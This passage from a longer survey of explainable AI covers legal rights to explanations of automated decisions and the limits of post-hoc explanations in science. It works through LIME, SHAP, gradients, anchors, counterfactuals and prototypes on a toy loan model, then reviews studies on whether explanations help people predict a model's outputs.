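
People will have to wait longer to use this right. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays to technical standards and national supervision. The new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement formally covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore concludes that Article 86's practical reach follows the new timetable.

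In the United States, lenders have a narrower duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons specifically, and usually gives no more than four. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders often use standard phrases, such as that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. A letter that gives "your overall financial profile" as the reason would probably fail this test, while "your income was too low" would probably pass, even though it gives no threshold and does not mention the debt ratio.

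### Who chooses the explanation

A causal claim about a past output implies what the output would have been without the cited factor. An investigator can therefore test the claim even after the bank has retired the model, as long as the bank kept a working copy and Maria's original application. If the bank deleted the model, an investigator could only look for patterns in the surviving decisions.

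Testing an explanation matters because the organisation that gives it often has a stake in it. The Austrian court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's account was wrong. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court worried that companies could supply false information if nobody could verify it. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the company must explain the discrepancy. It added that if the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

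Rerunning the model can show that an explanation is false, but not that it leaves out other true explanations. The bank could truthfully tell Maria that she would have received the loan if her income were 45,000, if her savings were 50,000, or if she were a man. Rerunning the model would confirm each statement, but the bank has an obvious reason to leave out the last.

Bordt and colleagues base their case against post-hoc explanations on this freedom to choose. They distinguish adversarial settings from cooperative ones, such as debugging or scientific research, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, a bank that expects a dispute wants its decision to be hard to contest and has no incentive to give real insight into its model. Realistic models have far more inputs than the invented one, so the bank has many more explanations to choose from and can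 pick one without anyone noticing. They conclude that local post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in such settings.

Babic and Cohen instead object that some methods approximate a complex algorithm with a simpler one, and so produce only reasons that the system might have had. As Price summarises their argument in Jotwell, these explanations are "insincere" because nothing guarantees that the reasons are the actual ones. Someone who wants to know whether a decision rule is racist or sexist therefore cannot rely on them. Applicants who compare notes may also find that their explanations imply different rules, which would damage their trust in the system.

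The charge of insincerity does not apply to every explanation. "You would have received the loan as a man" is not an approximation, because the archived model either approves the altered application or refuses it. Bordt and colleagues' objection is harder to answer, since it also applies to true explanations. One remedy is to let someone other than the bank choose what gets explained. The law already lists forbidden factors, so Maria's lawyer or a regulator could demand to know what the model would have decided had she been a man.

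Bordt and colleagues argue that someone with enough access to test an explanation would usually do better to test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. This is persuasive for factors on a legal list, because the regulator knows what to look for. It is less persuasive for a mistake that nobody suspected, such as savings entered with a digit missing, because an explanation may provide the first clue. Their argument is therefore a reason not to rely on an explanation that an interested party has chosen, but it doesn't show that an explanation is useless when a court has set the question and can check the answer.

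Both groups would sometimes avoid the problem by not using opaque models. Bordt and colleagues see this as the only solution if society is unwilling to leave the deployer any discretion. Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but might accept opaque models in parts of medicine where those perform better. If the bank's old model had been interpretable, anyone who read it would have seen the separate threshold for women.

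### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists also use explanations of models to study the phenomenon being modelled, rather than to predict the model's next output. A researcher may train a network to recognise a disease from tissue samples and ask which features it relied on, hoping to learn something about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

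Here f is the function that represents the phenomenon, h* is the trained model, and g* = E(h*) is the explanation that a method E produces from the model. Scientists judge reliability by comparing the outputs of h* with the outcomes in f, and faithfulness by comparing g* with h*. Neither comparison uses information about how f produces its outcomes, so even perfect scores on both would not show whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

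Their first example is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources. Explanation methods showed that the networks relied partly on the image edges and on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the reliance on markers by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The explanation was faithful, but the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different places. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

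Testing at more hospitals will not always expose such a problem. Suppose that in every available patient, illness goes together with both a cloudy area in the lung and a particular position on the table. If one model reads the cloudy area and another reads the position, they make the same predictions for every patient, so no test on those patients can distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them. To get one, researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone identically, and both require already knowing something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

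The difficulty remains even if a model is right about every possible input and uses no irrelevant feature. Two such models can compute the same outputs through different internal steps, with only one matching the steps in nature. A faithful explanation would describe either model accurately, so the researcher can't tell from reliability and faithfulness which one she has. If researchers build known causes into a model's design, an explanation may describe the real structure, but Oh and Jin reply that this structure came from the researchers' assumptions. They conclude that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but only with support from existing theory, comparable systems or new tests.

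Two years earlier, Oh (2024) sounded more optimistic in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. He argued that scientists gain understanding by moving back and forth between a model's behaviour, the explanation methods, their own knowledge and experiments. An explanation can contribute to this even if it is only approximately true, as long as researchers acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests.

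His main example was a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. The best model gave more weight to alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than to beta cells, the traditional focus of diabetes research. The explanations also drew the researchers' attention to fat cells. They then measured the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found it significantly shorter in people with diabetes after accounting for age, sex and body mass index. One proposed reason is that substances released by the fat cells affect the islets.

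Oh called these findings genuine contributions to understanding how the disease develops. By the stricter 2026 standard, the measured distance is evidence of an association in human tissue, and the idea about released substances is a hypothesis that still needs an experiment. The two papers differ less than their titles suggest, because the earlier one also required empirical validation. The later paper adds that no improvement in the model or the explanation can replace that validation.

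In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) similarly think that explanation methods can help scientists understand the world as part of a wider research process. They think researchers should make the results testable, as Douglas required of scientific explanations. They illustrate the benefits with the history of scurvy. In 1797 the British navy began giving its sailors lemons every day, but the remedy sometimes failed, and for more than a century nobody knew why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective. The identification of vitamin C in the 1930s explained these failures and led to cheap synthetic supplies.

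For this purpose, how well an explanation helps someone predict the model is a poor measure of its usefulness. "The network relies on the side markers" helps someone predict its output for the next X-ray, and helps the engineer who has to repair it, but provides no information about the lungs. The diabetes researchers, by contrast, no longer needed their network once it had drawn their attention to the fat cells. They still needed predictions, as Douglas's account suggests, but about what they would find in the tissue.

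## What each method says about cases it has not seen

So far the bank has written its explanations by hand. In practice a program would generate them, and each explanation would depend on the method the program used. The methods differ in what they imply about other applicants, and the loan model is small enough that we can check each implication.

The first applicant again has I = 0, D = 1 and S = 0 (income too low, debt ratio acceptable, savings too small). The second has I = 1, D = 0 and S = 0. The model refuses both. Some methods give results that also depend on who else applies, so we assume that the three conditions are independent and that each holds for half of all applicants. The eight possible inputs are then equally common. The model approves five of them, so its average output is 0.625, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.

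### LIME

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a surrogate near a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. An explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output is called a feature attribution.

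Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as a copy's distance D from the original x grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates, for instance by capping the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the surrogate is faithful near the explained input. They warn that if the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well. The program can measure the misfit on the altered copies and report it to the user.

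The loan model has only eight inputs, so we can use all of them instead of a sample. If they all count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is

g = 0.25I + 0.25D + 0.75S

With a threshold of 0.5 for approval, this classifies all eight cases correctly. The second applicant scores 0.25, a refusal.

But LIME counts inputs more heavily the closer they are to the applicant. Suppose each changed condition cuts an input's importance to a quarter. The best fit becomes −0.096 + 0.64I + 0.16D + 0.84S, which is closer to the model's output for the applicant, and for the same applicant with a sufficient income. It wrongly approves the second applicant, with a score of 0.544, but classifies the other seven cases correctly. The inputs near the applicant mostly have an acceptable debt ratio, so the fit gives that condition little weight. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the weight on debt falls towards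 zero. If each changed condition only halves the importance, the surrogate classifies all eight cases correctly again.

Readers can learn little about other cases from a LIME explanation unless they are also given the width of its neighbourhood. The random choice of copies can also affect the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME explanations have their own sources of uncertainty.

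One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples led to a useful prediction about unseen cases. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class. From this, a reader can predict that the classifier will do badly on messages from elsewhere, but only because the reader already knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

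### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's joint payoff among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to explain model outputs in a method called SHAP. The method uses the model, the case to explain and a population of other cases. It starts with the average output for the population, fixes the features one at a time at their values in the case, and records how much the average changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order in which features are fixed, it averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

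Let v(T) be the average output when the features in the set T have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The loan model has three features, which can be fixed in six orders:

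| Order of fixing | Income | Debt ratio | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, savings | −0.125 | 0 | −0.500 |
| income, savings, debt | −0.125 | 0 | −0.500 |
| debt, income, savings | −0.250 | +0.125 | −0.500 |
| debt, savings, income | −0.500 | +0.125 | −0.250 |
| savings, income, debt | −0.250 | 0 | −0.375 |
| savings, debt, income | −0.500 | +0.250 | −0.375 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.292** | **+0.083** | **−0.417** |

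Apart from rounding, the three values add up to −0.625, the difference between the average output of 0.625 and the applicant's output of 0.

The model approves the application if the income alone rises to 40,000. A reader who removes the income term from these numbers to estimate the result of earning enough would wrongly predict another refusal, because the remaining terms, 0.625 − 0.417 + 0.083, come to about 0.292, well below one half.

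The Shapley values are correct, but they don't compare a low income with a sufficient one, which is the comparison the applicant wants. They assign each feature a share of the difference between this output and the average output. The income value of −0.292 combines comparisons in which the applicant's savings are fixed with others in which savings vary. When savings vary, a low income often makes no difference, because half of all people have enough savings to get the loan anyway. Each comparison also sets the applicant's income against the population's mix of incomes rather than a sufficient income.

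Of the 128 candidate models that fit the refusal, only the bank's actual model produces exactly these three Shapley values, whereas 64 are consistent with the explanation "your income was too low". But to identify the model from the values, an applicant would have to know how common each input is and solve a set of equations. Hardly any would do that, and the obvious way to read the numbers gives the wrong prediction.

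Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attribution of this additive form with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen v. That choice determines whether the remaining features vary as they do in the whole population or only as they do among people who share the fixed features.

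In the loan example, the two choices give the same values because the conditions are independent. They would give different values for a district that the model ignores and where most people are poor. If the remaining features vary as they do in the whole population, the district gets a value of zero. If they vary as they do among people in that district, it can get a negative value, because knowing that someone lives there lowers the expected output. Moving house would not change the model's output, which a reader could correctly infer only from the zero. Günther and colleagues report that the whole-population version is mainly used in practice.

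Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if one replaces its measure of closeness with a particular set of weights. With three features, those weights count an input that keeps only one of the applicant's conditions as much as an input that keeps two. SHAP explains a single output, but it is not local in the sense of giving more weight to similar cases.

### Gradients and saliency maps

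The gradient of a model at an input gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. For an image classifier, a saliency map shows the size of this rate at every pixel. Strictly, the gradient describes the model's behavior only on inputs almost identical to the one being explained.

The loan model's gradient is zero for income, debt and savings, because a small change in any of them, such as raising the applicant's income from 38,000 to 38,100, doesn't change the output. The gradient is correct, but anyone who took it to mean that income doesn't matter would be badly misled.

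Many models instead produce a score that changes smoothly. If the score is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues show that this can fail even when the function is nearly linear. The function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from the line x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so we can't infer the trend from the slope at one point. Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are uninformative, in their sense, if all we know is that the model is differentiable, but become informative if we also know that its slopes and curvature are small.

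Two common variants use more than one point. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline b, such as an all-black image, to the input x and gives feature j the number

(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

These numbers add up to f(x) − f(b), the change in the model's output when the whole input replaces the whole baseline. They do not measure how the output changes when one pixel changes and the rest of the image stays the same.

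### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

An anchor is a rule that the explained case satisfies and that is meant to be enough for the model's output. A program tries out candidate rules, runs the model on cases that satisfy them, and looks for a short rule that rarely fails. Two numbers describe a rule R:

precision(R) = the proportion of cases satisfying R that get the same output as x

coverage(R) = the proportion of all cases that satisfy R

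For the refused applicant, the rule "I = 0, so refuse" has coverage of 1/2 but precision of only 1/2, since half of the people with low incomes have enough savings to be approved. The rule "S = 0, so refuse" has the same coverage and precision of 3/4. The rule "I = 0 and S = 0, so refuse" has coverage of 1/4 and precision of 1. Adding the debt condition would halve the coverage without improving the precision.

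The applicant can see from the anchor "I = 0 and S = 0" exactly which other cases it applies to, which isn't possible with LIME or SHAP. The anchor doesn't cover the second applicant, so it gives no prediction for them. Precision, like Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of sufficiency, depends on who applies. In the population where "your income was too low" had a sufficiency of 0.95, a program that accepted 95 per cent precision would stop at the shorter rule "I = 0, so refuse".

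In its ideal form, a counterfactual explanation names the smallest change that would alter the output, the v that minimises

‖v‖ subject to f(x + v) ≠ f(x)

If we measure changes in euros, 2,000 more in income is a smaller change than 45,000 more in savings, so the explanation is "an income of 40,000 would have been enough". Other measures can give other results. If we count changed conditions, for example, the two options are tied. To compare either option with a change in the debt ratio in euros, we first have to decide how many euros one percentage point is worth.

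If a counterfactual makes the smallest change that alters the output, any smaller change leaves the output the same. Günther and colleagues call this a strong counterfactual and note that practical programs rarely find one. These programs search near the input until they find a case with a different output, but the outputs for cases in between could differ from the original too. The result is exact for that one altered case, but the same explanation would be false for an applicant whose debt ratio was also too high.

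Counterfactual explanations are uninformative by Günther and colleagues' standard unless we know a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for anchors and Shapley values, which are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree and informative if the tree is known to be shallow. But their standard concerns the model as a whole, so a correct counterfactual can fail it and still help the applicant.

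### Prototypes and concepts

Some explanations consist of examples, such as prototypes. A prototype is a real or typical case that a program picks to represent an output, often because the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the case being explained. The bank might show the applicant one typical refusal, in which none of the three conditions holds, and one typical approval, in which all three do. Such examples imply that similar cases get similar outputs, but the reader has to decide what counts as similar.

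A reader who compares a new case with both prototypes and counts matching conditions will predict approval whenever at least two conditions hold. For the loan model, this prediction is right in seven of the eight cases, including the second applicant's. The exception is an applicant who has only large savings, whom the model approves. Two prototypes can therefore be enough to predict most cases if the reader happens to judge similarity in a way that suits the model. A reader who thought income mattered most would make worse predictions from the same two prototypes.

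Concept-based explanations use ideas that are not themselves input features, such as stripes in a picture. Someone collects examples with and without stripes, and a program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates them. The program then measures whether moving along that direction raises the score for "zebra". If it does for most pictures of zebras, the explanation says that stripes count towards that output. This covers a whole class of pictures, including new ones. But to predict an output from it, a person must be able to tell whether a new picture contains the concept as the network represents it. The direction may also reflect other differences between the examples, such as the presence of grass if all the striped ones were outdoor photographs.

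### Different explanations of the same refusal

Most of these explanations are accurate on their own terms, but they lead to different predictions about new cases. The table shows the predictions that follow from a straightforward reading of each one.

| Explanation of the refusal | Same applicant, income raised to 40,000 (model approves) | Second applicant (model refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with all inputs counted equally | approve | refuse |
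| Surrogate weighted towards the applicant | approve | approve (wrong) |
| Shapley values, without the terms that no longer apply | refuse (wrong) | refuse |
| Gradient | no prediction | no prediction |
| Anchor "I = 0 and S = 0" | no prediction | no prediction |
| Counterfactual "an income of 40,000", read as a rule | approve | approve (wrong) |
| Two prototypes | approve | refuse |

They also differ on which feature mattered most. Savings have the largest Shapley value, the counterfactual changes only income, and the anchor gives no ranking of the two.

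Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent said they encountered it in their daily work. When two methods rank the features differently, a practitioner has little evidence about which to trust. The loan example suggests that some disagreements don't need resolving, because the methods measure different things. But if a practitioner wants to know how the model's output changes when the income rises, there is only one correct answer.

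*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often, and lets the developer control how much they agree. This could reduce confusion for practitioners, but explanations that agree can still mispredict new cases. The anchor and the counterfactual both leave out the debt ratio, and the surrogate weighted towards the applicant gives it the smallest weight. All three make debt look unimportant, and none correctly predicts the second applicant's refusal.

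### Explanations scored as predictors

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's outputs from it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used this as a test of SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each feature, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE). A partial dependence plot shows what the average output would be if everyone had a given value of one feature and kept their other features. ALE builds a similar curve from small changes in the feature, so it does not have to run the model on unlikely combinations of features.

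Selbæk and Hammer predict the output for a new case by reading the height of each feature's curve at the case's value for that feature, then adding up the readings and a constant. SHAP and LIME give numbers for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer first calculate these for many cases and, for each feature, average the numbers from cases with similar values to get a curve. They fit no other model, because a flexible one might pick up patterns that the explanation did not contain.

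For the loan model, the partial dependence of income is 0.5 when income is too low and 0.75 when it is sufficient, a difference of 0.25. Repeating this for debt and savings gives exactly the surrogate 0.25I + 0.25D + 0.75S. This follows from Selbæk and Hammer's proof that, when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best approximation that treats each feature separately.

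The score, R², measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's numbers. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. It can be mediocre even when every decision is right. The surrogate for the loan model classifies every case correctly, but its R² is only about 0.73 because income and debt matter only in combination, and only when savings are small. No sum of separate effects can reproduce that pattern.

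The refused applicant's Shapley value for income was −0.292. The average is −0.125 over the four kinds of applicant with a low income and +0.125 over the four with a sufficient income, so the difference is again 0.25. When pooled, the Shapley values of all eight kinds of applicant rebuild a surrogate that makes no wrong predictions, although one applicant's values alone led to a wrong prediction.

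Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model, scoring predictions on cases not used for the explanations. The average R² was 0.798 for SHAP, 0.713 for ALE, 0.702 for partial dependence and 0.540 for LIME. The difference between ALE and partial dependence was too small to be reliable. When they shuffled the values along each curve, all four scores fell below zero, so the scores did depend on what the explanations contained. LIME's low score was partly due to scale, since it rose to 0.762 when they rescaled each curve.

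The ranking also depended on the data. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial datasets with independent features, as the theory predicts. It did better only on the real datasets, where features are related to one another. So the results don't support a general claim that SHAP explanations are the most predictive.

Selbæk and Hammer also compared the predictors with the real outcomes, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original models scored 0.917 and the predictor built from SHAP scored 0.895, while an additive model trained directly on the data scored 0.900. They conclude that an accurate opaque model with explanations performs well, because the user keeps the accuracy and loses little of what a simpler model would have shown. But someone who only wants an additive summary that predicts outcomes could train the simpler model instead.

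Selbæk and Hammer also tested six ways of scoring explanations, including their own, by damaging explanations and checking whether the scores fell. Their score rated the intact explanation higher 96.7 per cent of the time, about as often as the best established measure. Two measures that reward a focus on few features rated the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. Simplicity may make an explanation easier to use, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

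This test measures the predictive content of a large collection of explanations. LIME's curves, for instance, came from 300 explained cases per model. An analyst at the bank could assemble such a collection, but the refused applicant receives only one explanation. As Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge, the test also doesn't show whether a person could make the predictions. Finding that out requires studying people.

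### What a single attribution leaves open

Theoretical results for a single explanation are much less encouraging. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature attribution alone is enough to tell how the model behaves near the explained input, for example whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which may be a population or a single reference case. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

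The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the explained value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption.

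Suppose that a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then for any way of using the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, which reaches this limit. So without further knowledge of the model, the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

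Suppose three models use income as their only feature, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, and someone earns 50,000. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 with income, the second's falls steadily from 1 to 0, and the third's is always 0.5. All three give this person 0.5, which is also their average output. A complete method must therefore give income an attribution of zero in every case, although a higher income would raise the first model's score, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the kind of inference this example rules out, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results.

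The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions can still be informative about some models. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can read its behaviour exactly from the attribution. The theorem also does not directly cover the loan model with three yes/no conditions, which the Shapley values identified completely. But narrowing the set of possible models does not always make an attribution reliable. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope at least a quarter of the time.

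They also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature slightly and checked whether an attribution would have shown the direction of the effect, and whether it would have shown that the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, and people reading a saliency map usually care about regions.

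In these experiments LIME sometimes beat SHAP, whereas Selbæk and Hammer ranked SHAP first and LIME last. The findings are compatible because which method predicts better depends on the cases the user wants to predict. Bilodeau and colleagues used one attribution to judge the effect of a small change to one feature, which suits methods that use only nearby points. Selbæk and Hammer pooled many attributions to predict outputs across a whole dataset, where SHAP's use of the wider population helps.

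More broadly, Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for all its inputs must already be simple, and they prove a first version of this claim. One remedy they suggest is for the developer to disclose how simple or stable the model is, so that fewer possible models are consistent with a given explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose that the output can change at a rate of at most L, and that a user wants to detect whether a feature can move it by at least ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen runs, they can guarantee detecting this with a probability of

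1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough for a probability of 90 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In their example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, the user needs roughly 20,000 runs. The applicant who asks about an income of 40,000 needs only one, but the bank has to be willing to run it.

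## Testing whether explanations help people

Selbæk and Hammer used a fixed rule to turn explanations into predictions. To find out what people can do with explanations, researchers ask them to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations, and compare their scores. Other studies test whether explanations help people make better decisions, such as which card payments to block. An explanation may help with one of these tasks but not the other.

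### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed version of that input. In a forward test of the loan model, participants might see a few decisions with explanations and then predict the decision for a new applicant. In a counterfactual test, they might see the first applicant's refusal, with the explanation "your income was too low", and then predict what the model would decide if that applicant had the second applicant's income and debt ratio.

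In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a forward test in which participants see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this prediction is trivial for many explanation methods. For example, the LIME explanations in their study included the model's predicted probability, and the anchor "I = 0 and S = 0, so refuse" states the output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine a heat map that encodes only the model's output. Participants could use it to predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the model works. In their forward tests, both teams therefore explained some inputs and tested participants on others without explanations.

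In a counterfactual test, participants can keep looking at the explanation because it concerns the original input. But researchers still have to choose the changes carefully. For example, the explanation "An income of 40,000 would have been enough" gives away the answer if the changed input is the same applicant with an income of 40,000.

Hase and Bansal also measured accuracy after participants had seen the same examples without explanations, because people can learn from examples alone. They balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs, because if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict 90 per cent of its outputs by giving the true answer and ignoring the explanations. Finally, they required a prediction for every input, because a method whose rules apply to very few cases would look too good if participants could skip the rest.

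### Calculating the gain

If a₀ is the participants' accuracy without explanations and a₁ is their accuracy with them, then

simulatability gain = a₁ − a₀

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 and the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, which means participants made a third fewer errors. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is also a gain of 0.10, but the normalised gain is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20.

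In the loan model, a person who reads "your income was too low" as a rule about income predicts better than one who always predicts a refusal, but the gain depends on the neighbourhood of inputs used. For the three inputs that differ from the first applicant's in one condition, the gain is 0.33 and the normalised gain is 0.50. For the six that differ in one or two conditions, the gain is 0.17 and the normalised gain is 0.25.

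Explanations with the same gain can have very different effects. Suppose explanations correct 20 predictions in every 100 but cause errors in 10 that would have been right without them. The gain is 0.10, the same as if they had corrected 10 and caused no errors. A bank that wants to avoid misleading its applicants needs to know both numbers. The normalised gain also assumes that perfect accuracy is possible, which it isn't if the model's outputs are partly random.

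### Predicting text and income classifiers

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the 39 tests produced 2,166 predictions. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

The study tested LIME, anchors, prototypes and a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that lead to a different output. A fifth method combined these four. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for changed inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

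The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
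| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold have intervals that exclude zero. LIME improved predictions on tabular data by between 2 and 20 points, and prototypes improved them on counterfactual tests by between 1 and 18. With the average accuracy before explanations as the baseline, the normalised gains are about 0.38 and 0.26. Most of the other intervals include both no effect and a gain of ten points, so the study doesn't show that those methods are useless.

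Even the two clear results are weaker than they look. In twenty comparisons at this significance level, we would expect about one positive result by chance even if no method worked. For the prototype condition, Hase and Bansal built a separate network that classifies inputs by comparing them with learned prototypes. Participants predicted that network's outputs, so the result does not strictly concern a post-hoc explanation.

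One example shows how explanations can fail. An anchor explanation attributed a model's positive rating of a review to the word "bittersweet". When that word was replaced with "teary" and two other words were altered, the model rated the review negative. The anchor applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no prediction for the new version. LIME gave all three altered words weights too small to suggest that the rating would change. Only 7 of 13 predictions of the new rating were correct.

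Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings helped people predict better. The composite explanations were among the best rated for both kinds of data, but their effect on people's prediction accuracy was unclear.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP. The researchers asked 46 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a neural network would class homes in Boston as low, medium or high in price. Participants in a trial run had tended to rely on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

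After three explained examples, participants with LIME made 20 correct predictions out of 48, and those with SHAP made 15 out of 44. The difference was not significant, and the scores were not far above the one in three expected from random guessing among the classes. The task was hard, though, because the network had misclassified both homes in the test.

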